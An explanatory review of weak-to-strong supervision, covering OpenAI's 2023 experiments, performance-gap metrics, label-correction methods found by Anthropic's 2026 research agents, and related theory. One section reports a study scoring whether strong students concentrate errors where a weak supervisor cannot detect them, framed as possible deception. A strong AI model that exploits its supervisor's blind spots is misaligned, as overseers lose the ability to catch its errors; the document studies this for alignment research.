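# How weaker language models have been used to guide stronger ones, through labels, decoding, weights, data and hidden states

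## What it means for a weaker model to guide a stronger one

Weak-to-strong supervision is the use of a smaller, less capable or less aligned language model to shape the behaviour of a stronger one. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then adjust it so that it follows instructions, tells the truth or declines harmful requests. Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as people want. The guidance for this adjustment usually comes from people or from a model at least as good as the one being trained, but in weak-to-strong supervision it comes from a weaker model.

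### Two motives

Researchers have two reasons for wanting this to work, and the reasons have little to do with each other.

One reason to have a weaker model guide a stronger one is to study supervision. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard alignment technique, reinforces the behaviour that human raters score highly, so it depends on raters who can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when a model produces a million lines of complicated code that no rater can follow. Models that capable are hard to experiment on today, so they proposed an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human and a large model takes the place of the superhuman one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes the same substitution. Burns and colleagues concede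 that the analogy is loose in at least one respect, because a small model's mistakes may be of a different kind from the mistakes people will make.

The other motive is to avoid tuning the large model directly. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* that this takes a great deal of computation, and that outsiders cannot do it at all when the owner keeps the model's weights private. Reinforcement learning needs especially heavy computation because the model in training has to write out many attempts at each problem, and every attempt takes longer on a larger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore suggest running reinforcement learning on a small model and transferring the resulting changes to the large one.

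The two motives, supervision and cost, put different demands on a method. In the supervision case, nobody has correct answers for the tasks that matter, and the weak model's errors are the entire problem. Work motivated by cost starts with a good training signal, such as a checkable maths answer or a well-tuned small chat model, and the only problem is avoiding the expense of repeating the training at full size. A technique that transfers good chat behaviour from a small model to a large one may therefore save a lot of money without helping us understand how to supervise tasks that people cannot judge.

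### How a language model produces a token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, never from later ones, and the feed-forward part processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update in one line:

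h_k = h_(k−1) + attention_k + feedforward_k

Here h_k is the hidden state of a token after layer k. The running sum is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. It does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher who adds a vector at layer 15 changes the input to every later layer.

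Once the last layer has finished, the model takes the final hidden state of the last token, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. That gives one score per possible next token. These scores are the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the remaining steps: a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the model draws a token from that distribution, and, with the new token appended to the text, the process starts again. For a token i with logit z_i, softmax gives

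p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

Several weak-to-strong methods do little more than add numbers to logits. If only three tokens are possible, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to B's logit alone raises B to about 71% and lowers A to about 26%. Adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds against the others, here by e² (about 7.4), while adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

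### What pretraining and fine-tuning change

The weights, which are the numbers inside the layers and matrices, stay fixed during all of this and change only in training. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not readily follow instructions. Post-training, or fine-tuning, then adjusts the same weights further, using example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), pairs of better and worse answers, or a reward.

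According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mostly sets the format and style of its answers. If so, a weak supervisor only has to bring out what the strong model has already learned. Burns and colleagues give this reason for expecting a strong student to do better than its teacher.

Studies of models' internals partly support this view. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in two families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Post-training left factual knowledge in the same places and barely moved the direction in hidden-state space that separates true statements from false ones. It did change the direction for refusing harmful requests, so we can't assume that every aligned behaviour already exists in the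 base model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined cases where a model's hidden states contain the answer to a question but its reply does not reflect it. It found that post-training mainly altered how the information reaches the reply, which sometimes improved the replies and sometimes made them worse. The change was not limited to the last layers, though the word "superficial" might suggest that it would be.

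### Where a weak model's signal can enter

The path from text to token, together with the training that shapes it, offers five places for a weak model to have an effect.

The most obvious way for a weak model to guide a strong one is to supply its training target. The target can be a weak label, which is the weak model's prediction used in place of the correct answer. If the weak model labels a film review as positive, training makes the strong model more likely to answer "positive", whether or not the review was. The target can also be a score for each token. Feng and colleagues score each token by how much more or less likely reinforcement learning made it in the small model.

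A weak model can also choose or write the examples that the strong model trains on. This influence is less direct. A weak model that only chooses examples may change the outcome of training even if every answer in the data is correct, because it determines which answers the strong model trains on.

A third way for a weaker model to guide a stronger one is through the weights. A developer with two checkpoints of one model (versions saved at different points in training) can subtract one checkpoint's weights from the other's and add a multiple of the difference to a model's weights. The two sets of weights must have the same shape, so simple subtraction doesn't work between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

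Models of very different sizes can share a vocabulary, in which case their logits line up token by token. The method of Liu and colleagues requires only a shared vocabulary. At each step of generation, it takes the difference between a tuned small model's logits and those of its untuned version, and adds it to the large model's logits. The large model's weights do not change, but the small models have to run alongside it whenever it generates text.

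Finally, a weaker model can guide a stronger one through hidden states. A researcher can add a concept vector to the residual stream partway through the layers, which changes everything computed afterwards. The vector is a direction associated with a concept such as honesty. Hidden states differ in length between models, and even when the lengths match, the individual numbers need not mean the same thing, so a vector from a small model needs translation before it can be used in a large one. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a method for this in *ConTrans*.

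Dong and colleagues call a method external if the strong model learns from data that a weak model has labelled, filtered or written, because the supervision is then in the data. More broadly, they describe earlier work as either training strong models from outside or treating them as black boxes. Their own method works inside the hidden space, and they present it as the first internal method for weak-to-strong alignment.

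Dong and colleagues' division of the field suits their own method, but its categories overlap. Arithmetic on weights is not really a black-box technique, and training on weak labels also changes hidden states by changing the weights. They write that external supervision still requires alignment training, yet they call the logit methods "non-training" in their experiments. Both statements can be consistent, because the logit methods leave the large model untrained but need an already tuned small model. ConTrans also starts from an already aligned small model, however, so this requirement does not set it apart from the logit methods. The remaining difference is practical. Writing into hidden states requires access to the strong model's internals while it runs, whereas adding to its logits requires only its output scores.

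### What "weak" refers to

The word covers at least three different relations, and studies often combine them.

The weaker model is usually the smaller one. Burns and colleagues made their weak supervisors by fine-tuning small pretrained models on correct labels for a task, then had them label new examples for a much larger model. Although small, these supervisors had training on the task that the large model lacked.

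Weak can also mean less capable, though not necessarily smaller. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) guides a strong base model using the difference between two weaker models, so neither has to be good in absolute terms. The pair is either one model before and after reinforcement learning or two base models of unequal strength. Feng and colleagues likewise do not assume that their weak model reasons better than its student. In one of their set-ups, the teacher has fewer parameters than a student but is already better at competition mathematics, and they say this is not a strict weak-to-strong comparison.

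In the third sense, "weak" means an earlier or less aligned checkpoint of the same size. Dong and colleagues classify one such method as weak-to-strong supervision. It works on the parameters of unaligned and aligned models to get from the unaligned model to the aligned one. In such cases, the weaker models are earlier versions of the stronger one.

A weaker model can also be better aligned than a stronger one. In ConTrans, Dong and colleagues typically transfer from a "weak yet aligned" source to a "strong yet unaligned" target, so the weak model is better at the one thing it passes on. Succeeding at this differs from getting a strong model to outperform a supervisor that makes mistakes on the task being taught.

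### Two ways to score the result

The usual measure for training on weak labels is the performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues defined it from three scores on the same test: the weak model's score, the strong model's score after training on weak labels (the weak-to-strong score), and the same strong model's score after training on correct labels (the strong ceiling).

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

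If the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 70%, and the strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, then the student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, and PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

PGR doesn't show how wide the original gap was. In the example, a one-point change in the student's score changes PGR by 0.05. If the weak model had scored 78%, the same change would move PGR by 0.5, so ordinary noise could be mistaken for a large improvement.

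Descriptions of the ceiling also differ. Anthropic explains a PGR of 1 as the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same work by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, defines it more modestly, as matching the student trained on correct labels. A better training recipe might well beat that student and push PGR above 1. Experimenters can measure the ceiling only because they have the correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation that motivates the supervision research.

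Work on cheap tuning tends to report a different fraction, the gap closed. Liu and colleagues define it as

gap closed = (guided score − untuned score) / (directly tuned score − untuned score)

All three scores belong to the large model: with guidance from the small models, without any tuning, and after ordinary tuning at full size. The untuned large model is the natural floor when the goal is to save on tuning, because the question is how much of tuning's benefit the shortcut delivers. The weak model's score, which does not appear here, is needed when the concern is supervision and the question is whether the student outperformed its teacher.

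Take the same example and suppose that the untuned strong model scores 40%, with 80% for direct tuning as well as for the ceiling. The two fractions then come apart like this:

| Score of the guided strong model | PGR | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At 60%, the strong model has closed half the gap but is no better than the small model that guides it. Base models can score very low at first just because they don't answer in the expected form, and guidance that fixes only the form will then close a good part of the gap. PGR can also mislead. If the untuned strong model had scored 65%, already above the small model, guidance that changed nothing would close none of the gap but still give a PGR of 0.25.

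## Training on weak labels in OpenAI's 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested training on weak labels with base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. These models are now several generations old, and their scores date from 2023. Anthropic's 2026 study reports newer results for performance gap recovered (PGR), but researchers still use the 2023 procedure and study the questions it raised.

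### The procedure

For each language task, the researchers split a labelled dataset in half and fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor or teacher, on the correct labels of the first half. The teacher then labelled the second half, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They compared the student's score on a separate test set with the teacher's score and with the strong ceiling.

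The weak labels in the language tasks were soft, meaning they were probabilities. If the small teacher model gave an answer a 70% chance of being right, the student's target was 0.7 rather than a plain "yes", so the labels also conveyed the teacher's uncertainty.

Burns and colleagues ran the procedure in three settings. The first used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score 50%. In the second, the model read the moves of a chess game up to a puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The weak label was the small model's most probable move.

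The third setting was reward modelling, which comes closest to real alignment work. A reward model scores an assistant's answers by how much people would prefer them, and RLHF then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. The researchers used OpenAI's private data for training ChatGPT's reward models. They gave the model two answers to the same dialogue and had it predict which one a human labeller had preferred. They measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not use it to train an assistant.

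### What plain training achieved

Burns and colleagues use "naive" to mean training on the weak labels without further measures. They report PGR as a percentage, so 50% here equals 0.5 in the earlier examples.

| Setting | PGR from naive training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (median) | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
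| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; can exceed 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Roughly 10%; almost never above 20% | Stays low |

Students outscored their teachers in nearly every combination of model sizes. This was surprising because the students were trained only to imitate their teachers. The reward-modelling result was much less encouraging, and it led the researchers to conclude that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

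The models had seen records of chess games in pretraining, and the larger ones could solve some chess puzzles without fine-tuning. Training on labels from much weaker teachers made some large students worse at the puzzles than they had been untuned. PGR doesn't show this decline, but these students would score below zero on the gap-closed measure.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with public models. A Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The team used 25 datasets, including the original ones, and dropped four on which all its models were already near perfect. PGR was above zero on each of the other 21, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The replication did not cover chess or reward modelling, where the original results were mixed or poor.

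### Letting the student disagree

If the teacher is wrong about an example, naive training pushes the student towards the same mistake. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for a mismatch between a prediction and its target. For an example x, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the weak label. The student's rounded prediction, f̂_t(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this rounded prediction counts.

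The formula is equivalent to training on a single mixed target:

target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x)

Suppose the teacher's label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0, the target is 0.3, so training moves the student towards "no". With α at 0.75, the final value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident in "yes". For smaller students, α rose only to 0.5, which gives a target of 0.65 in this example.

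At that point a student could seemingly ignore its teacher altogether, since a "yes" that rounds to 1 can never get a target below 0.5. Two details counter this. First, α starts at 0 and climbs over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate while the student is learning what the task is. Second, the researchers reset t for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions round to 1, which keeps the student from reinforcing one answer for everything. The second detail also limits the method, because it assumes a known balance between a small number of possible answers, which free-form text doesn't have.

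With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive training. The researchers had checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although such labels would be unavailable in the situation they were modelling. However, they held back the largest model and about half of the language datasets until the end, which makes the gain with the largest student more credible.

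EleutherAI found a much smaller benefit from the confidence term. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but its average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This doesn't contradict the original result, because EleutherAI's two models were roughly in the size range where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect.

The EleutherAI team also had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. In another test, it removed examples whose labels disagreed with a simple classifier built on the strong model's activations. Neither method gave a consistent improvement. The team suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's ability on these tasks. That could be true at this scale, but a few failed remedies are little evidence for it, and OpenAI's large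 improvement over naive training at the widest gap between weak and strong models shows that naive training can leave much of the strong model's ability unused.

### Smaller steps and more relevant text

Bootstrapping is another way to deal with a large gap between the weak and strong models. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh data for the next size up, and so on until the strong model is trained. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate model sizes, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising as the gap grew, whereas under naive training it had flattened out.

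The same approach helped only a little in preliminary tests on the language datasets, and not at all in reward modelling. This is consistent with the naive scores, where PGR fell as the student grew only in chess. Chess was therefore the only setting where several small steps looked more promising than one big one.

In reward modelling, the researchers did get better results by first continuing ordinary next-token training on the dialogues and answers, leaving out which answer people had preferred, and only then training on weak labels. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling that had received the same extra training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, interprets the extra step as concentrating the strong model on the kind of input the task uses, which raises the accuracy that weak labels can then produce. Burns and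 colleagues caution that some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have carried some information that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

If a student fitted its weak labels perfectly on unlimited data, it would copy its teacher exactly and have a PGR of zero. It can therefore outperform the teacher only if it fits those labels imperfectly.

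Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell, well before it had finished one pass, or epoch, through the training data. Overfitting usually means that a model memorises particular examples over several passes. Here the student was learning the teacher's pattern of errors, which it could do without seeing any example twice.

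Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets. The researchers call this cheating and do not count it as a method, because finding that point requires correct labels. The confidence loss reduced overfitting to the weak labels. On the language datasets, when the gap between the weak and strong models was large, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points under naive training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

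Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, deliberately trained students for more and more epochs. The models, small public ones from the GPT-2 and Pythia series, judged which of two answers was less harmful. The students' accuracy dropped towards the teacher's level, and the largest GPT-2 model fell below the smallest, which had been its teacher.

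Burns and colleagues found that, on test questions the teacher got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to fit its errors. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

### Testing the explanation

Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong student model already represents the task well from pretraining, and that training on weak labels draws out this representation more readily than it teaches the student the weak teacher's peculiar mistakes. EleutherAI explains the same idea in terms of priors. The labels fit the teacher's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student starts with a much stronger prior towards the truth.

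There is decent evidence for the first part. On many of the tasks tested, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the relevant knowledge was not hard to reach. Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's hidden states. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning. The probe reached 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, so training on labels that contained errors had made the right answer easier to read from the hidden states.

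The second part is less reliable because it depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. In one experiment, the researchers built teachers from a subset of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce their errors exactly. The student barely improved on these teachers. When the researchers replaced the errors with random ones at the same overall rate, the student was far more accurate than its labels.

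In an even simpler test, the researchers added the weak model's verdict to every question, so that students could copy it without any skill. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under naive training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The students had the same pretraining as before, so latent knowledge alone can't explain the original gains, which also depended on the teacher's errors being hard to copy.

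A weak teacher may also contribute knowledge that the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that the teacher has been fine-tuned on the task, while the student, before training, has not. If a student with 60% accuracy learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%, the two may have known different things. On this view, weak labels add to the student's knowledge as well as drawing out what it already had, and two models that make similar mistakes would gain less from each other.

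### What the theory adds

Yao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the student can move from its teacher. Write E for a model's error against the correct answers and D for the disagreement between student and teacher, both averaged over the whole range of inputs. Then, for some constant C,

E(teacher) − C√D ≤ E(student) ≤ E(teacher) + C√D

If D is zero, the student's error equals the teacher's. The student can only improve on the teacher by disagreeing with it, but training on weak labels reduces disagreement. The right-hand side does not guarantee improvement either, because it also allows the student to be worse than the teacher.

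Under stronger assumptions, Yao and colleagues prove that the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two models disagree. Their proof extends an earlier result by Charikar and colleagues to a different measure of error. It assumes, among other things, that the strong model's features are already good enough to express the correct answer, which is the first part of the explanation.

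Neither result identifies which mistakes the student will inherit. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, address this by treating fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to features fixed in pretraining. They separate a model's principal features, which behave reliably from one sample of data to another, from the rest. Their main result, leaving out small terms, is

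prediction gap = ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling. The vector y holds the n correct labels. P_w keeps the part of y that the weak model's principal features can express, so (I − P_w) leaves the part they miss. P_s then keeps as much of that missing part as the strong model's principal features can express. The student inherits only the weak model's errors that the strong model is able to learn.

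A toy example from the same work shows how this plays out. Let y be a number to predict, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let z be independent noise of the same size. The weak model has one useful feature, a blend of y and z. In the version where y accounts for 60% of that feature's variance, its best prediction is

0.6y + 0.49z

and its average squared error is 0.40. The strong model's useful feature is y itself, and it also has a very large number of features that contain only noise. During training these let it reproduce the teacher's labels almost perfectly, including the 0.49z. On new data the noise features take new values and contribute next to nothing, so the student predicts about 0.6y. Its error is 0.4², or 0.16.

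The student has dropped the teacher's noise but still predicts values that are too small, as the teacher does, because its own main feature can express that bias. Error falls by 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24, which matches the guarantee above because it equals the average squared disagreement between student and teacher on new data. So a near-perfect fit to the weak labels need not be harmful. It does harm when the fitted errors carry over to new examples, as they evidently did in the overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed.

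Part of the formula does not involve the labels, so it can be used to estimate in advance how well different weak models would supervise a given strong one. Xue and colleagues found that this estimate correlated strongly with the students' actual errors in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models. In one set of experiments, 28 smaller models supervised Qwen-7B, and all of its weights were trained. The theory does not strictly cover that case, and the researchers had to approximate the features with rules of thumb, so they present this part as a proof of concept.

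### From weak models to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues name two ways their setup may be easier than the future problem it models, in which humans supervise stronger models. The first is imitation saliency, or how easily the strong model can copy its supervisor's errors. Future models will probably have learned from human text to predict what people think and say, including their mistakes. The models in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting the outputs of small language models. If human errors turn out to be easy to copy, the test that included the weak teacher's label in the question may be a better guide than the main results.

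The second is pretraining leakage. The GPT-4 family had very likely read simple science questions similar to those in the test datasets, with human answers. Pretraining text doesn't contain similar demonstrations of superhuman judgement, so that kind of knowledge may be harder to draw out. An experiment with images partly addresses this worry. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a simple classifier on top of a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 41%. Weak labels can evidently draw out a skill that nobody demonstrated in pretraining, though classifying photographs is very different from judging work beyond human understanding.

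Both differences would make the 2023 scores too optimistic. Because results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concludes that developers would need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision to tell whether a model had generalised as they hoped.

### When a second goal conflicts with the teacher's

An average score can also hide where a student goes wrong. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, asked whether a strong model might behave well on matters its weak supervisor understands and badly elsewhere. They trained students on weak labels for harmlessness while adding a second, conflicting goal. One version directly rewarded harmful predictions, while a more realistic one also trained the student on helpfulness data.

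They then looked at the test cases that the student got right when it trained for harmlessness alone and wrong once the second goal was present. Their "deception score" is the share of these lost cases that the strong model knew and the weak model did not:

deception score = lost cases known only to the strong model / all lost cases

A model counts as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

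In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model. The scores rose as the gap between the models widened. Part of this rise is expected because a stronger student knows more that its teacher doesn't. Yang and colleagues checked this for one teacher and found that the score grew faster than the share of test cases where the student had such knowledge. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

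These experiments don't justify the word "deceive". The researchers supplied the conflicting goal themselves, and the score measures where the errors fall but doesn't explain them. A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern without the student working out what its teacher doesn't know. Where the weak model is unsure or mistaken, its labels train the student only weakly towards harmlessness, so a competing goal will change the student's answers there first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their tests without a second goal, where a higher score might just reflect more wrong labels in the area that only the strong model knows.

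The practical risk is similar on either reading, because the errors are concentrated where the supervisor is least able to detect them. Training only on correct, confident labels did not reduce the scores. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model did reduce them, but the weak model still failed to detect a considerable share of the errors.

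## Anthropic's 2026 study of correcting weak labels

The remedies in the 2023 experiments mostly tried to limit the effect of bad labels on the student during training. Another option is to identify the weak labels that are probably wrong, then correct them or give them less influence. Several such methods came from an experiment in which Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, search for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher.

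### The task and the search

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two public models with roughly 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers wanted a pair that took little compute to experiment on, with a wide gap in performance and a teacher that still did better than guessing. In all three tests, the model chose between two labels. In the chat test, it predicted which of two answers people preferred. In the maths and coding tests, it classified a proposed solution as correct or incorrect. Part of each test used material unlike the training data. In coding, for example, the student trained on easy to medium problems and was also tested on harder ones.

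Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including naive training and training only on labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR on the chat test was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

Each agent had its own workspace with no correct labels. It could run any experiments it chose, read the other agents' findings on a shared forum, and send its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as interpretability or reweighting the data. In a run without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few ideas, such as self-training. Anthropic reports that their PGR in that run was almost three times the human figure, compared with a little over four times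 in the main run.

The comparison with people is uneven because the two researchers were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and spend far more hours on them. The rules were also looser than in 2023, because a method could draw on the strong model's knowledge without relying much on the weak labels.

### Estimating when the teacher is wrong

One of the agents' methods, the EM posterior, treats each weak label as evidence about the correct one. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the unobserved correct labels and refitting the model used to estimate them. The method reached a PGR of 0.78.

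The method starts from the strong model's opinion before any tuning. It shows the model each pair of answers, A and B, under several prompt wordings and in both orders, and records a margin each time:

margin = log p(A) − log p(B)

A positive margin favours A. Three wordings and two orders give six margins per example. Together, the margins give a prior, the probability that A is better before the teacher's label is taken into account. Their spread shows how stable the strong model's preference is across wordings and orders.

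Next, the method estimates how often the teacher says "A" when A is better, and how often it says "A" when B is better. These rates vary from example to example, depending on the teacher's confidence, the size and spread of the margins, and whether the two models agree. Since there are no correct labels to check against, the method picks the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, given the strong model's prior. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources:

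P(y | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | y) · P(y | margins)

Here y is the correct label, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the strong model assigns probability 0.8 to A being better, and the teacher's label is B. The method estimates that, on examples like this one, the teacher labels B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better.

| | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
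| Strong model's prior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the teacher says "B" | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Posterior (product divided by 0.46) | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The weak label was B, but the new training target gives A a probability of 0.70. If a more reliable teacher chose B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the products would be 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B, and the target would give B a probability of 0.69.

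The student trains on these revised targets. Its predictions then replace the untuned model's, the method estimates the teacher's rates again, and the cycle runs twice.

The confidence loss from 2023 also mixed the strong model's predictions into the training target, but at any point in training it gave them the same weight on every example. In the EM posterior, the weight depends on how reliable the teacher appears to be on that example. However, the method estimates this reliability only from the strong model's predictions. Where the strong model is confidently wrong, a correct teacher will look unreliable, and the method may override its label.

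### Keeping the labels that fit

Overlap density, with a PGR of 0.75, changes no labels. It keeps half of the training examples and drops the rest.

The method first runs every example through the untuned strong model and saves one vector from a hidden layer, called the example's embedding. Examples that the model represents in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. Each example then gets a score that combines four things:

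- how well a simple classifier, fitted to other examples, can predict its weak label from the embedding
- what share of its nearest neighbours have the same weak label
- how crowded the region around it is
- how close the teacher's confidence is to about 89%, on the theory that more certain labels may rest on a shortcut and less certain ones may be noise

The student trains on the top half, balanced between the two labels.

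Suppose the teacher labels one example "A" but gives "B" to nearly all the examples that the strong model represents similarly. The odd label is probably a mistake, and the method will tend to drop it. A consistent bias is harder to catch. If the teacher always favours the longer answer and the embeddings reflect length, its labels will be easy to predict and similar examples will have matching labels. In the theory of Xue and colleagues, these are the errors a student inherits, because its own features can express them.

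Wen and colleagues call overlap density an "alien" idea, meaning one that people might not have considered, but at least the name is older. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) used it for the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard pattern that only the strong model can learn. The weak model labels these examples correctly by using the easy pattern. The strong model can then learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to examples that lack the easy one.

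To find such examples, Shin and colleagues first set aside the examples that the weak model labels with little confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. They then look for confidently labelled examples that resemble the ones they set aside. The agents' method has no such step, so the earlier theory doesn't directly explain its score.

### A probe, then a search for consistent answers

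The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail reached 0.93. It begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones without labels. The method gives the strong model each pair of answers in both orders. At every layer it fits a probe whose output should flip when the order is reversed, and it keeps the layer where this works best.

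The probe sorts examples into two groups but doesn't show which label each group should get, so the method picks the assignment that matches most of the weak labels. Examples on which the probe and the teacher agree then get a high weight, while those on which they disagree get a much lower one, because one of the two must be wrong. The student makes one pass over examples sampled according to these weights, still training on the teacher's labels.

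After that, the method stops using labels. An evolution strategy makes small random changes to a set of weights added to the student, tries each change and its exact opposite, and moves towards whichever scores better. The score for an example is

(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

where p₁ is the student's probability that the answer shown first is better, and p₂ is the same probability after the two answers swap places. The first factor measures consistency and the second confidence. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the student backs the same answer both times and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If both are 0.9, it is just favouring whichever answer comes first, and it scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The method repeats all this from 16 random starts and pools the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

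A student can score highly without answering correctly. One that always chose the longer answer with full confidence would score 1 on every example. The earlier pass over weak labels therefore has to teach the student to judge roughly the right thing, and the search can then make its judgements more confident and less dependent on order.

### Reading hidden states and writing into them

Overlap density and the CCS probe both use the strong model's hidden states to assess labels, but neither adds anything to those states. The assessments affect the student only through training on selected or reweighted examples, and the finished student runs without the probe. The EM posterior doesn't need hidden states because its margins come from output probabilities.

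Writing means changing a hidden state while the model runs, typically by adding a concept vector v with some strength c:

h′ = h + c·v

An accurate probe is not enough to show that adding its direction to the hidden state would steer the model toward right answers. To judge labels, a direction only has to correlate with the right answer, and it could do so by tracking a careful tone that usually accompanies right answers. Adding that direction might make the model sound more careful without making it more accurate.

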